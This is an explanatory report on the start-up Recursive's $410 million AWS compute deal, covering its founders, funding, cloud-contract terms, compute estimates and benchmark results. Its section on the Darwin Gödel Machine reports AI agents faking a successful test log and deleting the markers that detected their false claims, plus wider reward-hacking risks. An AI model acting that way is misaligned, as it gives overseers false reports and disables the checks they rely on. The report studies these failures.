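# Recursive's $410 million computing deal with Amazon Web Services

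## What is Recursive, and what did it agree to buy from AWS?

Recursive is an artificial intelligence (AI) start-up with about 25 employees and offices in San Francisco and London. It launched publicly in May 2026 as Recursive Superintelligence and aims to build AI that improves itself. On 28 July 2026 it announced that it would run its research system on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computers in its data centres. The deal's price, given in Amazon's press release *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), is $410 million, or roughly $16 million per employee.

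Recursive is buying compute, the processing capacity needed to train, run and test AI models. A cloud provider such as AWS owns the machines and rents them to customers over the internet, so a small company can use a large data centre without building one. Most of the work happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips originally designed to draw images on screens. They suit AI training because they do many calculations at once, and training a model largely consists of doing enormous numbers of simple calculations side by side. The term "accelerator" covers both GPUs and rival designs, such as Amazon's Trainium chips.

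Recursive's plan to use AI agents helps explain the company's odd proportions. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. For example, it might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Recursive wants agents to do the work that a research lab would normally hire people for, and every experiment an agent runs uses chips. Socher sees growth as "less about headcount and more about agent count", according to The Next Web's *Recursive is spending two-thirds of its funding on one AWS bill*.

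### The aim

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself, and the improved version then carries out the next round of improvements. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, gives the reasoning in The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report: "AI is code. And now, AI can code." Programs train an AI model, and other programs run it afterwards. If a model can write better versions of those programs, it can help produce a better model, which can then try to improve the programs again.

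According to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026), Recursive wants its system to improve its own code, the "harness" (the auxiliary programs around a model that help it give better output), and the infrastructure for training and running models. Some of these changes would make a model more capable. Others would only make it cheaper or faster, which would still let Recursive run more experiments for the same money.

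Recursive wants to start with AI research because the system's output is most directly useful to the system itself in that field, and then move on to other sciences. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a post by GV, one of the two lead investors, describes the first goal as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which the team would later apply to problems in medicine, batteries and fusion. The company's ultimate goal, as its original name indicates, is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field.

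None of this existed when investors funded Recursive. Socher told the New York Times in May that the technology would take years. Recursive published its first results, on three benchmarks, in June. Mullick (2026) noted in *Recursive Superintelligence signs $410 million AWS compute deal* that the company had no consumer product by the time of the deal.

Nor is Recursive alone in the attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are far larger, are after the same thing. The difference, at least as The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) draws it, is that those companies live by selling access to their models and use AI to speed up their research on the side, while Recursive has organised the whole company around the loop. (There is also a separate start-up called Ricursive Intelligence, with an "i", whose founders used AI to design chips at Google. It has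 a similar goal and a similar valuation, and the two are easy to mix up.)

### The founders

Socher comes from Dresden and finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2014. That year Socher also co-wrote GloVe, a method that turns words into lists of numbers so that a computer can work with their meanings, and founded MetaMind, which sold image and language software to businesses. Salesforce, the business software company, bought MetaMind in 2016. Socher became chief scientist at Salesforce and left in 2020 to co-found You.com, which began as a search engine and now sells AI models a way to search the web. As of May 2026, Socher was still chief executive of You.com while also running Recursive, according to The Star.

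Most of the seven co-founders come from the big AI labs. The fullest account of their careers is Amplify Partners' *Announcing our investment in Recursive Super Intelligence*. Amplify is an investor and the post has a promotional tone, but the jobs and papers it mentions are public record.

Jeff Clune and Tim Rocktäschel matter most for Recursive's research direction. Clune is a professor at the University of British Columbia who has worked at Uber and OpenAI. He specializes in "open-endedness", meaning algorithms that keep inventing new problems and solutions with no fixed goal. His group built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is probably the clearest small example of what Recursive is trying to do. The program keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write an altered version, tests that version on programming problems, and builds further versions from the growing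 archive. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, the agents' score rose from 20% to 50%. The gains came from changes like better code-editing tools and better handling of long inputs, which is much less than an AI designing its successor. Three of Clune's co-authors on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and Cong Lu, have joined Recursive.

Rocktäschel is a professor at University College London and was until recently a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, working on projects including Genie, a model that generates interactive virtual worlds. Rocktäschel also worked on Rainbow Teaming, which automates the search for prompts that make a language model produce undesirable output.

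Josh Tobin, the chief technology officer, was among the first 25 people at OpenAI. He left to run a start-up called Gantry (another Amplify investment), then returned to OpenAI and led its Deep Research agent. Tim Shi was also at OpenAI early on, working on AI that operates a computer, and later co-founded Cresta, which makes software for customer service calls. Caiming Xiong has worked with Socher since MetaMind and spent a decade at Salesforce. Yuandong Tian spent about a decade at Meta, much of it on making language models cheaper to train and run. Alexey Dosovitskiy co-invented the Vision Transformer, which processes images with the kind of neural network that language models use.

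Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, is also involved. The Star reports that Recursive hired him, while The Next Web describes him as an adviser.

This report counts eight founders because GV, a lead investor that should know, lists all eight by name. Other reports differ. SiliconANGLE counted Socher and six others, citing the New York Times, but the republished Times article says "seven other researchers". *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 2026), published in April before the company had announced itself, named only Rocktäschel and Socher as founders and placed Clune, Tobin and Shi on the team.

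Sources disagree on when Recursive was founded. BusinessCloud gives 2025 and SiliconANGLE gives "earlier this year", meaning 2026. In mid-May the company was six months old according to the New York Times and four months old according to The Next Web. The best evidence is in the Financial Times' *Months-old start-up Recursive Superintelligence raises $500mn for self-teaching AI*, which cites a filing at Companies House, the UK's register of companies, showing that Recursive incorporated in London at the end of 2025. Founders often start work before they register a company, which might explain the New York Times's figure.

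The London registration is also why Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) calls Recursive a London company, though Socher lives in San Francisco and the AWS press release has a San Francisco dateline. The company had about 20 staff in April, between 25 and 30 in May, and about 25 in July.

### The May 2026 round

In April the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the deal, reported that Recursive had raised at least $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, and that investor demand was so strong that the total might reach $1 billion. On 13 May Recursive confirmed that it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The valuations appear to differ because the second includes the $650 million raised and the first excludes new investment.

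The April valuation of $4 billion excluded the new money. Adding the $650 million gives exactly the May figure of $4.65 billion, so the price of the company probably had not changed between the two reports, only the amount of cash. On those numbers, the new investors bought about 14% of the company.

GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round with Greycroft, an American venture firm. Nvidia and AMD Ventures also took part, so two of the main makers of GPUs own shares in a company that plans to use many of them. Amplify Partners invested as well, and DCVC's *Recursive Superintelligence* lists the company among DCVC's 2026 investments. Amazon does not appear among the backers. Alphabet runs Google Cloud, which competes directly with AWS, so Recursive agreed to buy computing from a rival of one of its lead investors.

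### The July agreement

According to Amazon's press release, Recursive has signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to use AWS as the cloud provider for its automated research system. The two companies also plan to co-develop infrastructure for large-scale automated AI research.

The rest of the release is mostly quotations. Jason Bennett, who heads the AWS business with start-ups, argues that self-improving AI creates a growing demand for compute because each round of research produces the next experiment. He says the cloud lets Recursive rent many machines at once and run its experiments in parallel, turning "months of sequential research into days of parallel discovery". The release includes no measurements to support this sales pitch.

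The joint development is vaguer than the rental. The Next Web wrote that the two firms had "agreed to" it, but Amazon used the word "plan" and gave no budget, schedule or staffing, nor any indication of who would own the result. It could become a serious engineering project, or just involve AWS engineers helping a large customer set up its machines, which cloud providers do anyway.

The Next Web reported that Recursive is an ordinary customer and that AWS is taking no equity in it. Amazon did not address this in its release, which gives the report some indirect support. Amazon featured its $50 billion investment in OpenAI prominently when it announced that partnership, so it would have had little reason to leave out a stake in Recursive.

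The same comparison makes the gaps in the Recursive release stand out. For OpenAI, Amazon disclosed the kind of chip (Trainium) and the amount of capacity (2 gigawatts, a measure of the electrical power that the machines draw). For Anthropic, Amazon went as far as listing the generations of Trainium and gave a ceiling of 5 gigawatts. For Recursive there is a sum of money and little else. Amazon did not disclose:

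- The length of the term. "Multi-year" fits two years, at $205 million a year, as well as it fits five, at $82 million.
- The chips. Bennett mentions "purpose-built compute", which could be a hint at Trainium or could be a stock phrase. Without the type of chip nobody outside can work out how much computing the money buys.
- The payment schedule. Recursive might pay in equal instalments, or pay a large part up front, or start small and pay more as its use grows.
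- Any exclusivity. "As its cloud provider" sounds like a sole supplier, but nothing in the wording stops Recursive from renting elsewhere too.
- The exit terms, meaning what Recursive would owe if it wanted to stop early, or used less than it had expected, or ran short of cash.

The $410 million may be the minimum Recursive must spend, but this is uncertain. Cloud deals of this size are often committed-spend contracts, in which the customer promises to buy at least a stated amount over a fixed term in return for a lower price or guaranteed capacity. The Next Web uses the word "committed" to describe this deal, but Amazon uses only "agreement" and "collaboration".

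With that reservation, it is still accurate to say that Recursive has "committed" the money rather than "spent" it, because it has promised to make future purchases. As far as anyone has reported, it had paid nothing under the agreement on the day of the announcement, and it will be billed over a number of years that only the two companies know. The Next Web's headline blurs this by describing Recursive as "spending two-thirds of its funding" on a "bill", though the article itself is more precise.

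The two-thirds figure also needs careful reading. The exact share is 63%, and it comes from comparing the $410 million July contract with the $650 million funding round in May. Amazon's release does not make this comparison. It repeats the $4.65 billion valuation but does not mention the $650 million or where the $410 million will come from. The May money is the obvious source for the first payments, and The Next Web wrote at the time that some of it would go on large-scale computing. Later payments could come from new investment, or from sales if Recursive has a product by then. Socher seems to expect something like this, since he has said the AWS deal will probably be one of the smallest computing deals the company signs in the next few years.

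## How do multi-year cloud contracts work, and how much computing would $410 million buy?

The amount of computing Recursive gets depends on the type of contract and the price per chip, and Amazon disclosed neither. Cloud providers rent the same machines on several terms. In general, a customer who promises more in advance pays less per hour or gets a firmer guarantee of supply.

### Paying on demand and reserving chips

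In the simplest arrangement, called on demand, a customer starts a machine, pays for the time it runs and switches it off. Providers price the chips by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU used for one hour. In October 2026 AWS charged $6.88 per GPU-hour on demand for an H100, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a price survey the firm keeps updating. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is no longer the company's newest, but it is the usual benchmark for prices because so many providers rent it out.

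On-demand customers stop being charged when they shut a machine down, but they have no guarantee that one will be free next time. The newest chips may not be offered on demand as a standard option. AWS offered Nvidia's B300 chip through advance reservations and long-term plans, and referred customers who wanted on-demand capacity to their account managers (*Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available*, 2025).

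AWS's advance reservations, called Capacity Blocks, let customers book GPUs on a future date for short jobs. AWS places the machines close together so that they can exchange data quickly, according to its *Capacity Blocks for ML*. A block lasts from one day to several weeks, and customers can book up to eight weeks ahead, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. The customer pays the reservation fee when booking. Under AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, that day's rate applies even if AWS changes its prices before the block starts.

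A Savings Plan lasts longer, with the customer committing to a steady hourly spend for one or three years and paying a lower rate. IntuitionLabs puts the discount at up to about 45–50%. However, the customer can miss a later price cut. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced a cut of up to 45% in H100 prices, but for Savings Plans it covered only purchases that took effect after 4 June 2025.

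### Committing to a minimum spend

Very large customers usually also sign a committed-spend contract. AWS's version is the Enterprise Discount Program, often called a Private Pricing Agreement in newer paperwork. AWS negotiates each contract privately, so most of the public detail comes from consultancies that help customers bargain with it. These consultancies have a commercial reason to emphasize the risks, but they agree on the main steps.

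The term runs from one to five years, and each year has its own minimum spend, usually higher than the last. AWS discounts the bill by a percentage fixed at signing, according to Redress Compliance. Red Hat, which sells its own software through AWS, tells its customers that larger and longer commitments earn larger discounts. The customer's AWS bills count towards the year's minimum. If the bills total less than the minimum at the anniversary, AWS invoices the difference, a payment that Redress Compliance says "buys you no usage". Condense's *AWS EDP shortfall penalties and how to avoid them* (2026) says any unused commitment does not roll over into the next year.

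If Recursive's contract followed this pattern, with equal minimums, the company would commit to about $137 million a year for three years. If it used only $90 million of computing in the first year, it would owe AWS another $47 million for computing it never used. Using more in the third year would not recover that money. A company of 25 people that is still building its system could easily misjudge how much computing it will need in the first year, so it would want a minimum that starts low. Redress Compliance advises customers to ask for the right to carry a shortfall forward, lower the commitment by up to 10%, or get a discount on the shortfall. Software bought from other companies through AWS's online marketplace can also count towards the minimum, up to a cap.

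The way AWS counts spending toward a commitment can make a difference of tens of millions of dollars on a deal this size. Redress Compliance, an adviser, interprets AWS as counting usage at its price before the discount. Another adviser, nOps, says that only the amount after the discount counts. With an assumed discount of 10%, Recursive could meet a $410 million commitment by paying $369 million under the first interpretation. Under the second, it would have to pay the full $410 million, but would get about $456 million of services at list prices. Redress Compliance takes the disagreement among advisers as proof that customers can negotiate the clause. To anyone outside the deal, the $410 million could therefore mean spending before or after the discount.

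This kind of commitment fixes how much the customer spends but not which chips it uses, which gives it some protection when better hardware arrives. AWS plans to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027 with ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from AWS's annual conference. A customer with a dollar commitment could move to the new chip, unlike one that had reserved particular older chips for five years. But a percentage discount does not protect the customer from price increases. If AWS raises its list price by 20%, the same $410 million buys about 17% fewer hours, unless the customer has also negotiated a fixed rate per chip.

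### Why both sides sign

For the customer, the main attraction in 2026 was probably access to computing capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). When demand is this strong, a commitment may not bring a lower price. In April the data company Silicon Data found that some businesses were paying more than the on-demand rate to lock in future chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

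Data-centre companies earn less per megawatt of capacity on longer contracts, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year, recent three-year contracts just over $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Part of the gap could come from when the companies signed, since prices agreed before the 2026 shortage would have been lower. Still, the gap is large enough that what Recursive is paying per chip depends heavily on the length of its contract, which is undisclosed.

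The provider gets income it can plan around and sometimes borrow against. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) describes how smaller GPU clouds finance their chips with "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the machines. Lenders base the loan's size on the contracted revenue and consider the customer's creditworthiness. Amazon depends much less on such loans, but signed commitments still help it judge how much to build.

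A provider records revenue from a signed contract only as it delivers the service. It reports the rest separately as backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations. AWS's backlog stood at $578 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had at least doubled in a year, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of Amazon's call with investors. Amazon (2026) announced with its quarterly results that AWS was selling services at a rate of $184 billion a year. The backlog therefore equals roughly three years of sales at that rate. Recursive's $410 million would make up about 0.07% of the backlog, and AWS takes in that much about every 20 hours.

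### How rental prices moved in 2025 and 2026

Computing prices fell across all chips in 2025 and began rising in January 2026, Silicon Data's chief executive says in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. Many people in the industry had expected them to keep falling. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose about 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. The firm attributes the increase to a surge in the use of Anthropic's coding tools and of open models, and to new money raised by AI labs, including young labs like Recursive.

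AWS raised its reservation prices several times in 2026. In January it raised them by about 15%, including for machines with its own Trainium chips, according to InfoQ's *AWS Hikes EC2 Capacity Block Rates by 15%* (2026). On 1 July it raised them by about 20%, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). By October the H100 rate had risen again, from $5.19 to $5.97, by IntuitionLabs' count. The rate was $3.93 in March 2025, according to a worked example on AWS's pricing page, so the price of reserving a chip that was already three years old rose by about half in about 19 months.

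Other measures give lower prices and smaller rises. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 rentals at "neoclouds", the smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the middle advertised price was $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) shows that the median advertised price for a group of chips that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026. The median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but some of that increase may come from changes in which chips providers were listing.

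The market loosened late in the year, at least outside AWS. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips in November. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres, cut its price for Nvidia's Blackwell generation from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who thought some AI start-ups had committed to too much computing.

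Recursive announced its deal four weeks after AWS's July price increase and a few months before the surplus. If the contract fixed the rate per chip, Recursive avoided the October increase but may have signed when prices were near their peak.

### A worked example

A rough estimate of what $410 million buys needs five inputs, all of them assumptions:

- The price is $3 per GPU-hour, which is close to what neocloud customers paid for an H100 in October 2026.
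- All the money goes on GPUs.
- The GPUs run without pause for three years, or 26,280 hours.
- Each GPU can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, roughly the H100's peak when it works with 16-bit numbers. (An operation is one addition or multiplication.)
- The GPUs reach 40% of that peak on average. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a well-run training job might manage 30–50%.

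The arithmetic then goes as follows:

- $410 million ÷ $3 = about 137 million GPU-hours.
- 137 million GPU-hours ÷ 26,280 hours = about 5,200 GPUs.
- 137 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations × 0.4 = about 2 × 10^26 operations.

Over five years, the same money would keep about 3,100 GPUs running. The total number of operations would not change, because a longer term spreads the same GPU-hours over more time.

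At Cape Fear Advisors' figure of $20 million per megawatt per year, $137 million a year rents almost 7 megawatts. That would power about 4,900 H100s if each one needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. This is only a rough check on the cluster's estimated size, because recent contracts probably involve newer chips, but the estimate seems to be in the right range.

A cluster of this size is large for a team of 25 but tiny for AWS. Amazon installs one chip every 14 seconds, so it would install 5,200 chips in about 20 hours. AWS's chief executive said in December that the company plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

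The $3 price is low for an AWS customer, though. The table below repeats the calculation with AWS's reservation prices. The October H100 price comes from IntuitionLabs, and the others are the July–September rates on AWS's price list. The last column assumes that every chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. The peak is 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for Nvidia's B200 and 0.67 × 10^15 for Trainium2.

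| Chip and price | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Chips running for three years | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, assumed price | $3.00 | 137 million | 5,200 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| H100, October 2026 | $5.97 | 69 million | 2,600 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| B200, July–September 2026 | $12.36 | 33 million | 1,260 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Trainium2, July–September 2026 | $2.24 | 183 million | 7,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

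At AWS's list prices, choosing Nvidia's newer B200 over the H100 makes little difference to how much computing $410 million buys, because the B200 does more than twice the work for about twice the price. The two were already close in July 2025, when a given amount of peak performance cost $9.88 on the H100 and $9.14 on AWS's largest B200 system, according to a comparison of 90-day reservations in The Next Platform's *Sizing Up AWS "Blackwell" GPU Systems Against Prior GPUs And Trainiums*. If AWS raised its B200 price in October by the same 15% as its H100 price, the B200 total would fall slightly below 10^26.

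Trainium2 appears to offer the most computing per dollar in the table, but the 40% figure is optimistic for it because most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and engineers often need time to make it run well on others. At these prices, Trainium2 would still match the B200's computing per dollar if it reached about 24% of its peak performance.

For a company that mainly trains models, the estimate depends most on the price per GPU-hour. If an H100 costs $2.74 an hour, $410 million buys about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. At AWS's on-demand rate of $6.88, it buys 0.9 × 10^26. Raising the share of peak performance the chips achieve from 30% to 50% increases the total by a smaller factor, 1.7. To get an H100 for $3 an hour, Recursive would need roughly half off AWS's October reservation price. Savings Plans have offered discounts of about that size, and a customer spending $410 million has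 some bargaining power, but AWS had little reason to offer a large discount in July 2026. A total between 1 and 2 × 10^26 operations therefore seems more likely than a higher one.

### Why the total is not one training run

Recursive could not use all of the roughly 2 × 10^26 operations for a single AI model, because they arrive over several years. A 90-day training run on all 5,200 GPUs would take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, a twelfth of the total. Legal thresholds generally count the operations used for one model, so the contract total is not the right number to compare with them.

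Recursive could concentrate its spending by using the same 137 million GPU-hours to run 50,000 GPUs for about 16 weeks. But AWS would need 50,000 suitable chips free at once, at a time when its customers were taking new capacity almost as soon as it was ready. Recursive would also have no money left in the contract for anything else.

Some of the bill also goes on long-term data storage and the ordinary servers on which agents write and test code. These cost extra, while the hourly price of an AWS machine includes its ordinary processors, memory and fast network connections. If the storage and extra servers took 20% of the money, the deal would buy 20% fewer GPU-hours.

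The agents themselves need GPUs whenever they read or write text. Generating text usually uses much less of a chip's peak speed than training does, because the chip spends more of its time fetching the model from memory. A GPU-hour spent on agents therefore costs the same but yields fewer operations. If agents take up most of the machines, this could reduce the total number of operations by more than any plausible change in price. Recursive might instead pay another company to use its models. Those companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions in 2026.

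Experiments would use the GPU-hours that agents don't. If agents used half of the total and Recursive ran 10,000 experiments a year, each experiment would get about 2,300 GPU-hours, worth about $7,000 at the assumed price. That is enough to run one eight-GPU machine for 12 days.

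## How does Recursive's research system work, and what has it achieved?

Recursive's research system, now called the Eureka Machine, is a group of AI agents that run AI experiments with little human direction. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) first described the system publicly on 11 June, about seven weeks before the AWS deal. The company reported record scores on three benchmarks in June, and in October it released Flint, a small coding model that the system helped to build.

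### The research loop

The system needs a target that a computer can score, such as how well a small language model predicts text after five minutes of training. Agents propose a change that might improve the score, write the code for it and run an experiment. They then check the result and use it to choose the next experiment.

Each of these steps uses compute, because both the agents and their experiments run on GPUs. On NanoChat, one of the June benchmarks, each experiment trains a model on one GPU for five minutes, which costs 25 cents at $3 per GPU-hour. Two days of these experiments on one GPU would be 576 runs and cost $144. The agents that wrote the code could easily cost more.

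Recursive runs many threads of research at once and combines the promising ones. Combining them takes further experiments, because improvements don't always add up. For example, two changes might each speed up training by removing the same bottleneck, so using both would be no better than using one. The system also keeps useful information from earlier experiments, so that agents can build on what worked and, ideally, avoid repeating what failed. Reading this information also uses compute, because a language model does more computation on a longer input.

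A better score can be luck, because training starts from random numbers and the same program scores slightly differently each time. If scores typically vary by 0.001 and agents test 1,000 useless changes once each, the best one will probably look about 0.003 better than the original. Running it again with new random numbers shows that the gain was luck. Recursive ran its final NanoChat program ten times with different random numbers.

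Repeating an experiment does not catch reward hacking, because a program that exploits a flaw in the scoring will get a high score every time. The NanoChat clock, for instance, does not count start-up time, so a program that did some of its training during start-up would get a better score without learning any faster. Recursive says its system checks for reward hacks before it treats a better score as real progress.

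Recursive also chose benchmarks that make such checking easier, with clear scores, little variation between runs, and short experiments. A lot of AI research is harder to check. Testing whether an idea helps a large model can take weeks of training, and some qualities that developers care about, such as good judgement, are hard to score. Success on the June benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the system could do that kind of research.

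Other researchers have built similar loops. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a program that turns language models' ideas into code and tests them in parallel on GPUs. The program searched for better methods of post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The best method it found scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline.

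### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Recursive says it built on its team's earlier work. The most similar project is the Darwin Gödel Machine, the 2025 program from Clune's group that repeatedly rewrites coding agents. Its agents' scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

The archive of old agents was important to those gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept old agents instead of always building on the latest version, because an agent with a mediocre score sometimes turned out to be a good starting point for a better one. When the researchers removed the archive, the agents improved much less. They also improved less when the researchers stopped the agent that did the rewriting from changing. Recursive's use of many threads follows the same reasoning as the archive, but its system can also merge branches, whereas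 each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine descended from a single parent.

The same paper describes two cases of cheating. In one, an agent was supposed to run tests on its code but instead wrote a fake log that looked like the output of successful tests. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, and the agent went on as if its code had passed.

The researchers tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine itself to fix this problem. They added markers to the agents' output that showed when an agent had really used a tool, and rewarded versions that made fewer false claims. One version still made false claims but earned a perfect score by deleting the code that produced the markers, which left the scoring program unable to detect the claims. The researchers, who had told the agents not to tamper with the markers, found the deletion in the archive's record of changes.

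The second case is more worrying for Recursive. An automated check is itself a program, and agents that can edit the code around it may find disabling the check easier than doing the task. A company can keep the scoring code on a separate machine that agents cannot change, but someone still has to notice flaws in the scoring itself. Noticing them gets harder as the number of experiments grows, and Recursive is buying compute to run more experiments.

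Clune also helped build The AI Scientist, which generates research directions, runs experiments and writes papers on the results. One of its papers scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference.

### The June results

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model possible in five minutes on one GPU | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
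| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Make 235 small GPU programs run faster | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Lower is better on the first two benchmarks, and higher is better on the third.

The NanoChat task comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who published it as a starting point for automated research. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The better the predictions, the fewer bits a computer needs when it uses them to compress the text. A byte is roughly one letter of English, so a million letters would shrink to about 117,000 bytes at 0.9372 bits per byte and to about 114,000, or 2.8% less, at 0.9109.

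The previous best came from autoresearch@home, a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked on the task together. Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from that solution before comparing it with its own. Recursive's program was also 1.3 times as fast as the project's best one at training a model to match the one from Karpathy's original overnight run.

One of the largest gains came when the system added a table with entries for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, the units of text that language models read. A model normally has to work out from separate tokens that "New" followed by "York" means a city, but the table let it look up "New York" directly. There are far too many possible pairs to give each its own entry, so a formula called a hash assigns them to a limited number of slots, and some pairs share one. The model learns during training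 how much weight to give the table.

In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a July talk with the same title as the June report, Socher (2026) presented this as a sign that the system does more than adjust settings. That seems fair, but the idea resembles existing techniques, so it is better described as a good choice than as an invention.

Recursive then gave the system a much cruder program to start from. The system lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the autoresearch@home solution. Recursive warns against concluding that the system rediscovered years of research from scratch, because the language models behind the agents may have learned many of the public techniques in training, including those from autoresearch@home. The experiment does show that the agents could choose techniques that work well together, which is a useful skill in AI research but a different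 one from having new ideas.

In the NanoGPT Speedrun, entrants compete to train a model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts new text. At 3.28, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 4% on average (strictly, a geometric average), which is respectable with tens of thousands of possible tokens.

Recursive's time is less certain than it appears in the table. According to the written version of Socher's talk, Recursive published its code with a time of 77.3 seconds, measured on rented machines, and the official timing was still pending. Socher told the audience "seventy seconds", which was probably a slip or a rounding.

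SOL-ExecBench tests kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", engineers' slang for the fastest the hardware can run. A score of 0.5 means that a kernel is as fast as a well-optimized version in PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models, and 1.0 means that it reaches the estimated hardware limit. Recursive's system raised the best average score from 0.699 to 0.754, closing 18% of the remaining gap to that limit. Its lead ranged from 0.015 to 0.087 points across categories of kernel.

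Kernels also present obvious chances to cheat, for example by storing an answer from an earlier run and returning it without doing the calculation. Socher said Recursive had worked with Nvidia, which runs the benchmark, to look for reward hacks, and that "pretty much all" the kernels checked out. Nvidia knows its own chips better than anyone, which makes the check more credible, but it is also an investor in Recursive, so it is not fully independent.

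All of these records date from June, and some have probably been beaten since. Anyone can enter the speedrun, and the code for each record is public, so new entrants can build on it. AI models have also become much better at this kind of work during 2026. Even a record that stood for only a few weeks would show that the system was competitive at the time.

### "Years of human optimization"

In Amazon's press release for the AWS deal, Socher says that Recursive's system has already shown it can "outperform years of human optimization". The claim fits only one of the three benchmarks, the speedrun, because agents did much of the earlier work on NanoChat and the rivals on SOL-ExecBench included the AI companies Cursor and doubleAI.

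The speedrun began in 2024 at 45 minutes. Over about two years, 83 record-setting contributions cut the time to 79.7 seconds, and Recursive then cut another 2.2 seconds. The claim is true in the sense that the system's program was faster than the best one people had produced in two years. But people made the much larger improvement, since they made training about 34 times as fast and Recursive made it a further 2.8% faster.

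The gain is ordinary even compared with a single record. Going from 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds in 83 steps requires an average cut of about 4% per step. But the early records were easier to set, and Socher's slides plausibly describe Recursive's improvement as similar to or larger than recent human ones. If the system started from the previous record's code, as entrants usually do, it benefited from everything people had already found. Many of those people were also using AI, as Socher acknowledged in July.

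The size of the gain is less impressive than how quickly the system achieved it. According to Socher, it took a day or two on NanoChat and a couple of days on the kernels, and nobody on the team specialized in writing kernels. If a general-purpose system can match specialists within days on a task its owners know little about, a company can use it on many such tasks. Gains of 2.8% on each of 25 unrelated tasks within the same training process would double its speed.

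Gains on tiny models may not carry over to large ones. Prime Intellect tested other companies' models on a related speedrun and, in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, doubted that developers would use methods from this kind of contest in real training. Faster kernels should transfer better, since SOL-ExecBench takes its tasks from real workloads.

### What outsiders can check

On 14 October the Chinese business site Huxiu published *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), an article about investment in self-improving AI. It says that no company has yet made the full self-improvement loop work, and that even Recursive, valued at almost $4.7 billion, has not produced research results that others can verify.

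In June, Recursive published output from its runs so that others could inspect it and build on it. Anyone with eight H100s can run the speedrun program and time it. At AWS's October on-demand price of $6.88 per GPU-hour, a 77.5-second run costs a little over a dollar, plus the cost of start-up time.

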